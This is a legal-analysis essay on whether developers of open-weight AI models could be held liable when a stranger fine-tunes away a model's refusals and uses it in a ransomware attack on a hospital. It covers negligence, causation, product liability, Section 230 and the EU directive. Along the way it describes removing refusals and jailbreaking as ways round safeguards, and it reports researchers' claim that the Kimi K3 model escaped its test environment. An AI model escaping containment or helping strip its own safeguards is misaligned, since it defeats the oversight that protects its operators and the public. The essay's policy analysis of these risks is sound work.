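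According to the RAND report, most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrong if the wrong was reasonably foreseeable. Some courts require the wrong to have been especially foreseeable, and others refuse to impose liability even then.

Courts have differed on whether those who make or hold dangerous things owe a duty to people harmed when others misuse them. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the widow of a man killed by anthrax sent through the post sued over security at the laboratories that had held it. Florida's highest court ruled that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against theft and misuse. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court ruled that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, because the makers could not control the criminals and the number of possible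 claimants was very large.

An open-weight developer resembles the laboratory in that it held something dangerous and could have kept it, and the gun makers in that it supplied the public with a lawful product and then lost control of it. The model's tested capabilities should matter to whether the developer has a duty. Ramakrishnan notes that car dealers have no duty to check that their customers can drive. A judge could treat the developer of an ordinary model the same way, but recognise a duty for a developer that had seen its model break into networks.

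The developer may argue that responsibility should depend on control. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, proposes a duty that varies with the developer's control over its users. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* suggests dividing responsibility among model developers, who control training and release; product builders, who control deployment; and users, who control deliberate misuse. On this view, an open-weight developer has no duty to monitor how people use their copies. But the developer fully controlled the release until it posted the file, so the principle does not excuse a careless release.

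English courts are more cautious about holding someone liable for a third person's crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the flames spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owners were not liable, because they had no reason to expect a fire. Lord Goff accepted that a person may be liable for creating a source of danger that others can foreseeably set off, and the hospital could argue that publishing the model created such a danger. But English judges extend duties of care gradually, by analogy with decided cases, and no decided case closely resembles the release of a model. The claim is therefore less certain in England than in much of the United States.

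### What reasonable care would have required

In a well-known test for breach, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under this test, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it would have prevented (B < P × L). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that this definition is debated, and juries usually hear only that they should consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

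Ramakrishnan illustrates the comparison with invented figures. A catastrophe would cost $200 billion, and the developer can choose between three sets of precautions. Without any of them, the chance of catastrophe is 2%.

| Precautions (all figures invented) | Total cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Extra cost of this step | Expected harm that this step prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion |
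| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | 0.5% × $200 billion = $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | 0.4% × $200 billion = $800 million |

Every step prevents harm worth far more than it costs, so a developer that stopped at the advanced precautions would be negligent under Hand's formula. No court will have figures this neat, and the table leaves out what researchers, small firms and other members of the public would lose if the precaution were to keep the weights private. If the comprehensive precautions cost the public $1 billion in this way, the last step would cost $1.15 billion to prevent $800 million of expected harm, and a reasonable developer could skip it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful, partly because negligence takes account of such benefits to others.

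The figures also show that liability may be a weak incentive. Ramakrishnan's imaginary developer can lose at most its assets of $5 billion, and with no precautions its expected loss is 2% of that, or $100 million. It might well spend $50 million on the advanced precautions to be sure of avoiding liability. But it would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive precautions to avoid an expected loss of $100 million, unless it also cared about its reputation or the victims. Ramakrishnan is therefore only partly right that negligence law would give it a strong reason to adopt both.

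Courts also look at what others in the industry do. According to the RAND report, they will probably treat common precautions, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and installing safeguards, as strong evidence of what care requires. But custom is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that two tugs were unseaworthy without working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs did not have them.

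It is unclear which companies a court should compare an open-weight developer to. The developer cannot monitor users as a hosting company does, so a court would have to consider the precautions it could have taken before release. It could have removed the refusals itself, as an attacker would, and tested the resulting model. It could also have left hazardous material out of the training data, given hospitals and software makers early access so that they could fix their weaknesses, or published a less capable version. The hospital would have a good argument if the developer had tested only the version that refuses dangerous requests, knowing that people routinely remove refusals.

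Ramakrishnan reports that researchers have not yet found a way to make safeguards withstand tampering. A developer is not careless for failing to use technology that does not exist, so the hospital would have to argue that the developer should not have published the weights at all without effective safeguards. Weil doubts that negligence law can handle such a claim, because he thinks courts examine how carefully someone carries on an activity, not whether they should have undertaken it. Ramakrishnan disagrees, and some case law supports him. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid a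 substantial risk to others.

These authorities help the hospital less than Ramakrishnan's discussion may suggest. A model with many good uses differs from a drug that nobody should take. The cricket club in *Bolton* won because the risk was very small. The hospital would need evidence that the danger from this model was large compared with its benefits.

The developer's own tests are the most likely source of that evidence. A company that does not test has fewer damaging documents to hand over, which gives developers an incentive not to test. Failing to test can itself be negligent, but Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is serious enough that the law should also require developers to investigate dangers before release.

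### What the statutes add

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American courts often treat a defendant's breach of a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people against the kind of harm that occurred. Obeying the statute usually helps the defendant less, because courts tend to treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient.

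California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, so the hospital could not bring a claim under the statute. It could, however, cite a violation as evidence of carelessness.

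The hospital's loss may not be the kind that SB 53 is meant to prevent. A catastrophic risk under the statute involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that a stranger directed step by step would not qualify. It is less clear whether an attack would qualify if the stranger gave one instruction and the model did everything else.

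The published framework may be more useful. Suppose the developer had promised to test every model with its refusals removed before releasing the weights, and then released this one without that test. The hospital could show the jury a precaution that the developer had considered necessary. Ramakrishnan also quotes a finding in SB 53 that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". The finding does not create a duty, but it makes it harder to argue that the legislature wanted developers to have none.

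New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would not apply to an earlier release. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state lets victims sue under its statute, but both statutes refer to models that carry out crimes with little or no human involvement, which makes it difficult for a developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen such crimes.

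California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) discusses this duty, which would have extended to any "covered model derivative". That term included copies that other people had altered, unless they had used so much computing power and money on fine-tuning that the result counted as a new model. Removing refusals costs almost nothing by comparison, so the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over copies altered in this way.

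Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings. SB 53 has no equivalent rule about altered copies, but ordinary negligence law still applies. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that tort law in principle requires everyone to take reasonable care, including the original developer and anyone who modifies its model. A court could hold that a careful developer should have expected strangers to remove the model's refusals.

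### Whether the crime breaks the chain of causation

A careless defendant can escape liability if a later event breaks the causal link between its carelessness and the harm. Lawyers call this a superseding cause or *novus actus interveniens*. A deliberate crime is the classic example, but not every crime breaks the link. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out to buy wallpaper and left his client's front door unlocked. A thief stole her jewellery, and the English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was what he should have prevented.

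Under a similar principle in American law, a crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is what makes the defendant's conduct negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the modern trend as treating third-party misuse as a bar to liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it.

Abungu (2026) expects claimants in suits over AI agents to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on particulars. Here, the hospital would argue that it was foreseeable that a criminal would use the model against a weakly defended network. The developer would argue that it could not have foreseen this stranger, his method of fine-tuning or his choice of a hospital. The hospital has the better argument, because courts usually require a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not every detail of how it came about.

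English law may require more than foreseeability. Lord Reid said in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which young offenders escaped and damaged a yacht, that an intervening crime must have been very likely for the defendant to be liable. If a model is downloaded a million times, it may be almost certain that someone will use it in an attack, even though any one user is very unlikely to. The result could therefore depend on whether the judge considers the whole release or a single download.

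The developer could add that the stranger had to disable its safeguards first. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the developer would then have to prove who the user was, that he had bypassed the safeguards, and perhaps that the safeguards were adequate. That paper discusses jailbreaking, or getting past safeguards with cleverly written prompts. Fine-tuning the refusals out of downloaded weights is easier and more reliable, so a court might find it more foreseeable. *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but argues that negligence in creating an easily exploited tool may still support liability.

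### Proving which model was used and that it mattered

Because the developer has no record of how people use a downloaded model, the hospital may struggle to prove that the model played any part in the attack. Ramakrishnan points out that this difficulty rewards developers for choosing open release, the riskier kind. He thinks negligence law reduces the problem, since a developer that chooses open release without good reason is more likely to lose on breach. But that helps only a claimant who can identify the developer.

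Attackers sometimes leave evidence of which model they used. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported a malicious program, LameHug, that sent requests to an open-weight model while it ran. Investigators could identify the model as Qwen2.5-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the stranger instead used a model to write an ordinary program that ran without it, the hospital might find no evidence of the model. Police might still recover the weights from a rented server, or the stranger might boast about his method online.

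The hospital must also show that it would not have been harmed if the developer had been careful. Weil considers this requirement a serious weakness of negligence law. If the developer was careless in not testing the model, for example, the hospital has to show that testing would have led the developer to withhold or change it. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden when the defendant's carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed her twice the maximum dose of a drug. The federal appeals court in New York held that where an act is careless because it raises the chance of a particular harm, and that harm then happens, a judge may infer that the carelessness caused it.

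This would help the hospital if it had some evidence that the attacker used the model. It would help much less if the hospital could not tell which of several models he had used, because a relaxed rule about whether carelessness caused the harm does not identify the careless party. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a woman sue several makers of a harmful drug when she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken, and divided the damages by market share. Those companies had all made the same drug from the same formula, whereas models vary too much in ability for that solution to work well.

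### The argument that the attack would have happened anyway

Developers of open-weight models often say that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what criminals can already do. This added danger is called marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the argument in 2024 and urged researchers to compare open models with existing tools such as web search.

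Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them for biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, to assess how much risk their release would add. The fine-tuned models were less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, only slightly ahead of other open models. The company concluded that releasing the models would not increase the danger much.

On breach, the argument reduces the expected harm that precautions would prevent. Suppose that, in the invented example above, 90% of the expected harm would occur anyway because attackers would use other models. The three steps would then prevent $200 million, $100 million and $80 million of harm, respectively. The advanced precautions would still be worth their extra $40 million, but the comprehensive ones would no longer be worth $150 million. On causation, the argument could defeat a particular claim entirely,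 since the hospital must show that the attack would probably not have happened without the release.

One reply is that the argument depends on what else was available on the release date. Closed models are poor substitutes if their owners refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. A developer that advertises its model as the most capable one available to download will also find it hard to argue in court that the release added nothing to what people could already use.

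The best models for hacking have so far been closed. In April 2026 Anthropic said that one of its new models had found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company at first restricted access to the model. Ramakrishnan cites a prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that open Chinese models would have comparable abilities within a year and a half. The first developer to publish the weights of such a model would therefore add a great deal to what criminals can do, while the tenth might add very little.

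Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* cites cybersecurity researchers who say that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment. The model did not break into anyone else's systems. The incident shows that open models, like closed ones, can behave dangerously in ways their testers did not expect, but it is poor evidence of how much Kimi K3 would help a criminal.

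Another reply is that if each developer can point to the others, none may ever be liable, even though together they have made attacks easy. Small increases in ability can also add up, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. This is a good reason for regulators to look at the whole market, but it helps the hospital less, because the hospital is suing one company over one attack.

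Both sides could test the developer's claim by trying to repeat the attack on a copy of the hospital's network, using the released model and the alternatives available at the time. If only the released model succeeded, the marginal-risk argument would fail. If alternatives also succeeded, the hospital would probably lose on causation, unless it could show that the attacker had no access to them or had already tried them without success.

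Ramakrishnan goes further, arguing that once many models can carry out serious attacks, publishing another may help defenders more than criminals, because hospitals and software makers can use it to find weaknesses first. He treats the balance between attack and defence as an open empirical question. A court would have to decide that question on the evidence available at the time of release, and a small hospital without security staff could fairly question how it would benefit.

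### Which losses the developer would have to pay for

Negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, but much of the hospital's loss is income from cancelled operations and money spent on extra staff. Courts limit claims for purely financial loss because one accident can cost a very large number of people money.

*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows which losses a claimant can recover in negligence under English law. A contractor cut the cable that supplied a factory with electricity. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the profit on metal it could not melt while the power was off. By the same reasoning, the hospital could recover for equipment that the attack ruined, but not for income it lost merely because its system was unavailable. California's highest court took a similar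 approach in 2019, when it rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers after a gas leak.

The hospital would argue that scrambled or deleted files are damaged property. If a court accepted this, the hospital could recover more, but American courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. Ramakrishnan proposes a wider duty when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer, for example by defrauding a customer. This duty would help the hospital only if the court treated the attack as the model's conduct as well as the stranger's.

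Patients have a clearer legal claim if the shutdown injures them, but proving causation may be harder. In September 2020 a ransomware attack disrupted the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors investigated whether the attackers were responsible for her death, but dropped that part of the case because they could not show that the delay had made a difference.

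A court could also reduce the hospital's damages if the hospital had ignored warnings to update its software. Many American states divide responsibility among everyone at fault, and some would let a jury assign most of it to the stranger. In those states the hospital could prove every part of its case and still recover only a small share of its loss.

### Whether liability would end open release

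A developer that gives its weights away cannot charge users for the risk that one of them will use the model to commit a crime. If it had to pay for every such crime, its safest course would be to publish nothing. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) warned the US government that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values.

Ramakrishnan accepts much of this argument against strict liability. He gives the example of a model so good at teaching programming that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Holding the developer liable simply because its model taught the thief would discourage useful products, and he thinks virtually every court would refuse to do so. Insurers would also struggle to price the risk, because nobody can list everything people may do with a general-purpose model.

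Weil has the opposite concern, that negligence protects victims too little. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which the law imposes strict liability, making people pay for harm even if they were careful. He thinks a developer that has done the standard tests is unlikely to be liable in negligence when someone gets around its safeguards. American courts have generally refused to apply this form of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them, so his proposal would probably require legislation. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between strict liability and reasonable care as a core dispute over AI agents, and notes that open models make it even harder to divide responsibility.

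Liability is much less likely to end open release if the rule is negligence. Most published models do not give real help with serious crimes, and a developer that had tested for this and found nothing worrying would have a strong defence. Judges can also dismiss weak claims early by ruling that no duty exists. The RAND report still predicts uncertainty, because each state has its own tort law and developers may prefer a costly settlement to a trial. A university group might stop publishing because it could not afford even a successful defence.

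Some defenders of open models say that people who give something away for the public good deserve special protection. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces this idea to a discredited rule that once protected charities from lawsuits. Under judge-made law, someone who donates spoiled food can be liable just as a shop can. Legislatures have since given food donors limited protection, and Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, suggests that donated software could follow the same path. The comparison is fair when the donor could have avoided the carelessness, but less exact when a model works as intended. Spoiled food harms the person who eats it, whereas a victim such as a hospital is harmed because someone else misused the model.

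Legislators could offer developers some protection from liability in return for precautions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers who join a private oversight scheme from tort suits over misuse by users. Under a weaker version, courts would presume that these developers took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The presumption seems the better choice for open models, because it would give developers more certainty while still allowing a victim to sue a company that had concealed an alarming test result.

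Developers can also choose options between full release and none. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) stress that openness is a matter of degree, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing more capable weights only as developers show that doing so is safe. Trusted researchers might get the full weights, for example, while the public used a hosted version. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, calls for shared standards on when openness is justified. If the industry adopted them, courts could use them as evidence of reasonable care, and small developers would have a clearer idea of what the law requires.

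These answers work best for developers that courts can reach. Several of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American or English hospital might win a judgment against such a company and never collect it. Liability could make Western developers more cautious while criminals downloaded a foreign model. That would weaken the deterrent and strengthen Western developers' argument that their own releases had made no difference to the harm.

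## Product liability for a free download

If the hospital could sue under strict product liability, it would not have to prove that the developer was careless. This rule makes a business that sells a defective product liable for the injuries the defect causes. The hospital never used the model, but American courts generally let injured bystanders sue, not only customers.

Product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A ladder with a cracked rung has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from what its maker intended. If every ladder in the range tips over easily, the design is defective. If the ladder conducts electricity and nobody tells the buyer, the warnings are defective. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ashley St. Clair pleaded all three against xAI over Grok's sexualised pictures of her.

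The hospital would have to argue that the developer should have designed the model differently. Every download of a weights file is an exact copy, so the stranger did not get a faulty one, and a warning in the documentation would not have stopped him. The hospital would also have to show that the model counts as a product.

### Whether a weights file is a product

The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible property that a business distributes for use or consumption. It also includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Software is not tangible, so it must meet this second test to count as a product.

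American courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people nearly died after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the ideas in the book. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the Ninth Circuit considered charts different because a pilot uses one as a tool, like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

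A language model can be used as a reference book or as a tool. The stranger used it as a reference book if he asked it how ransomware works and then wrote his own program. He used it as a tool if he connected it to the hospital's network and it broke in on its own, and the hospital's argument is much stronger in that case.

The developer could also object that it sold nothing. Strict liability traditionally applies to businesses that sell the kind of product that caused the harm, but courts have extended it to some gifts. In *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates* (1967), the Texas Supreme Court held that a company giving out free samples of a hair product was in the same position as a seller, because it expected to profit from later sales. A company that releases weights to draw customers to its paid hosted service is doing something similar, but a university group that posts a model for other researchers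 is not. Meta is harder to classify, since it gives Llama away without an obvious paid product to promote.

### How courts have treated chatbots

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the most detailed American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, began using Character A.I., an app in which people talk to invented characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that he became addicted to the app and exchanged messages with a character from *Game of Thrones* moments before he shot himself.

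The defendants argued that the app was a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product claims, but she allowed Garcia to sue only over design choices, such as the lack of age checks and characters that imitated human hesitation, and not over the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Conway relied on a Florida decision that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a case alleging that the app had distracted a driver and caused a crash. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

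The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Lawyers suing OpenAI are making similar arguments.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In February 2026 a California judge coordinated their case with others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the eight cases discussed in the coordination motion. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without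 enough testing. The coordination order covers how the courts will manage the cases and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

The suits closest to the hospital's concern the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of them, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. In both arguments, OpenAI treats ChatGPT as something like the mushroom encyclopedia. The arguments would be weaker if the model had carried out part of the crime, as one may have done in the hospital's network.

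State governments have avoided the question by suing under consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states followed on 14 October, and Texas has also sued. The October complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite the danger of "rogue" agents committing computer crimes, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

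This approach could reach open-weight developers without a ruling on whether a model is a product. If a company told the public that its released model was safe because it refused dangerous requests, while knowing that anyone could cheaply remove the refusals, a state could call the statement deceptive. But the state would be enforcing the law for consumers, so the hospital might get nothing.

### What changes when people download the model

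A downloaded model looks more like a product than a hosted model does, because the developer hands over a file that runs without the developer's involvement. A developer of downloadable weights can't argue, as OpenAI can, that people are using a service on its own computers.

A design defect is harder to find in a downloaded model, though, because most of the flaws that Conway listed belonged to the app and not to the model. Whoever runs a downloaded model supplies the software around the weights, including any age check or button for reporting abuse. The developer remains responsible for the behaviour it trained into the weights, which could include the human mannerisms that Garcia complained about.

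American companies sued over online content often rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under this 1996 law, a provider of an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Section 230 doesn't apply to intellectual property claims, so the copyright suits against AI developers don't show how courts would apply it.

Courts have barely tested whether Section 230 covers text or images generated by a model. Conway's order did not address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* notes that OpenAI chose not to invoke it when a radio host sued the company for defamation, and won on other grounds.

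Two rulings of 24 March 2026 come closest. Both concerned fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese shares, and Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) compares them. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 protected the company. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false statements. Seeborg declined to apply Section 230 because he regarded the new wording as Meta's creation, even though the fraudsters had supplied the idea. He still dismissed *Bouck* in June because federal securities law barred the claims.

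Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, Section 230 would not protect the developer in the hospital example, because the model wrote the attack program even though the stranger asked for it. The developer would also have difficulty because the law protects providers of online services, and the stranger ran the model on his own computer. A site such as Hugging Face has a much better claim to protection, because it stores files that other people upload.

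### Models that somebody has changed or built into something else

A manufacturer is normally liable only if its product reached the user without substantial change. The developer would argue that the stranger substantially changed the model by removing its refusals.

New York's rule is the most favourable to the developer. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker was injured when his hand went through it. The state's highest court held that the maker was not liable for an alteration that destroyed a key safety feature, however foreseeable it was. The developer would argue that the model's refusals are a safety feature like the gate. The hospital could answer that the stranger only exposed a hacking ability the model already had, but cutting the gate also only exposed moving parts that were already there.

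The hospital has a better answer in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which involved a forklift truck with a removable overhead guard. The same court allowed the claim because there was evidence that the maker had deliberately built the truck for use without the guard. Developers publish weights partly so that people can fine-tune them, but inviting people to adapt a model for new tasks is not the same as designing it to run without refusals. The comparison therefore works best against a developer that also released an unrestricted version or published instructions for making one.

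Other states ask whether the maker could have foreseen the alteration. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), New Jersey's highest court held that a foreseeable change to a machine does not necessarily excuse a defective original design. This rule would favor the hospital, because people remove refusals so often that the developer would struggle to argue it could not have foreseen the change.

The developer might also argue that it supplied only a component. Under the usual rule, which Conway applied in *Garcia*, the supplier of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial role in building the part into the finished product and this made the product defective. Conway let the claim against Google proceed because Google had allegedly contributed AI technology and supplied the specialised computing that the app needed.

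Conway added that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. Open-weight developers will probably quote this remark, but it doesn't fit them exactly, because she compared the situation to a rival copying a drug company's label, whereas open-weight developers supply the working part itself. They are in a better position on integration, because they usually have no dealings with the companies that build on their models.

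This defence gives the developer little help in the hospital example, because the stranger used the model directly, not through a finished product containing it. It would matter if he had bought a hacking service that a criminal had built on the model. The developer could then argue that a general-purpose model is a sound component that the criminal misused. The hospital would reply that the ability to break into networks was a defect in the component from the start.

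### The safer-design test

Under the Restatement (Third), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Some states ask instead, or in addition, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. Raine's parents framed their case this way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California allows both tests. Under *Barker v. Lull* (1978), once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

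The hospital needs an alternative design that was available when the developer released the model. Refusals that survive fine-tuning would be ideal, but no one can make them reliably. Keeping the weights private would have worked better, but the developer would argue that a hosted service is a different product, and courts are reluctant to treat withdrawing a product as an alternative design. The hospital's best candidate is an open model whose developer removed the dangerous material from the training data.

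*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an experiment on this by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. They trained several text models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and others on data they had filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filter picked out documents containing suspicious terms, and a small classifier model then selected which of these to discard. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

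The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and did no worse than the other models on unrelated tasks. To imitate attackers who had downloaded the weights, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, roughly the length of two thousand books. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning. Safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few dozen steps, and the best of those the team tested lasted less than a tenth as long as the filtering.

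Filtering the training data did not stop the models from using dangerous information that a user put in the prompt or that a search tool might supply, so an attacker who already has the right documents can get round much of the protection. The models were also small by current standards, and the questions tested knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make one. But the method is practical enough for companies to use, and OpenAI said it had left some harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects out of the training data for its gpt-oss models.

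The experiment gives practical support to Smith's finding in *Getty* that a developer controls much of a model's output by choosing its training data. It also shows that this control can continue after release, because users cannot easily restore knowledge the model never had. However, filtering out dangerous knowledge can deprive users of a great deal they want, whereas Stability's users lost nothing they wanted when it filtered out watermarked pictures.

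The hospital's main obstacle is that a model learns to break into networks partly from the same code and documentation it uses to learn to write and repair software. Removing all of it would leave a poor programming assistant, and the developer would argue that such a model was not a reasonable alternative. Someone injured by a biological weapon would have a much stronger claim, because a developer can remove dangerous virology without making the model much worse for most users. *Deep Ignorance* appeared only in August 2025, so it is weaker evidence against a developer that released its model earlier.

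### The EU directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are deciding case by case. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states have to put it into national law. The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than the original text said, because of a correction made in May 2026. A developer that published its weights before that date will argue that the old rules still govern that model, even for people who download it later.

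The directive expressly includes software among products, whether people download it or use it online. Under its preamble, AI providers count as manufacturers, but information and "the mere source code of software" are not products. A developer might argue that weights are only information, but that seems unlikely to succeed, because weights determine what the software does and are not content for someone to read.

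The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Whether an open-weight model is exempt therefore depends on both its licence and the setting in which it was developed or supplied.

The preamble describes open-source licences as letting anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. Many open-weight licences are narrower. The original Stable Diffusion licence prohibited certain uses, and Meta's Llama licence requires the largest companies to ask for separate permission. The European Commission said in its guidelines on the AI Act that a licence with restrictions based on the number of users doesn't count as open-source. Those guidelines concern a different law, but a court might well take the same view here.

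Even a fully open licence doesn't protect a commercial supplier. Under the directive, a supply can be commercial "whether in return for payment or free of charge". According to the preamble, posting software on an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market, and non-profit organisations are normally outside the rules. The privacy association IAPP (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity. A university that posts a model would probably be exempt, but a company that releases one to promote its paid services probably would not. Courts have yet to decide how closely the release must be connected to those services.

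A company that builds an open-weight model into its own product is liable for defects in the model as well as for its own mistakes. If a non-commercial group published the model, only the company is liable, because the group never put a product on the market. If a commercial developer published it, the victim may be able to sue both the company and the developer, provided that either of them authorised the integration and the model made the product defective. Neither can use a licence term to avoid liability, because the directive does not let a contract limit the victim's rights.

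Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also becomes a manufacturer. Where no product safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial only if it increases the risk and the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment. Developers now routinely test what happens when someone removes a model's refusals, so removing them may not count as substantial. The original developer can still escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at release. A victim would answer that the defect was the ease of removing the refusals, which existed at release.

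A patient injured by the shutdown could claim under the directive, but the hospital could not, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes property and data used solely for professional purposes. If the patient proved that the model was defective, the developer could not reduce her damages by blaming the stranger. The court could order the developer to disclose its test results, and could presume a defect or a causal link if she faced excessive technical difficulty in proving it and showed that it was likely. The defect would be the hardest thing to prove, since it depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect and on reasonably foreseeable use. Under the preamble, such use includes some misuse, but the examples given involve careless workers and children, not criminals.

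The directive does not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still defines a product as goods or electricity. English courts have doubted whether software counts as goods unless it comes on a disk or other physical object. The Act also gives a defence to anyone who supplies a product outside a business and without a view to profit. An injured patient in England would therefore have a better chance suing in negligence.
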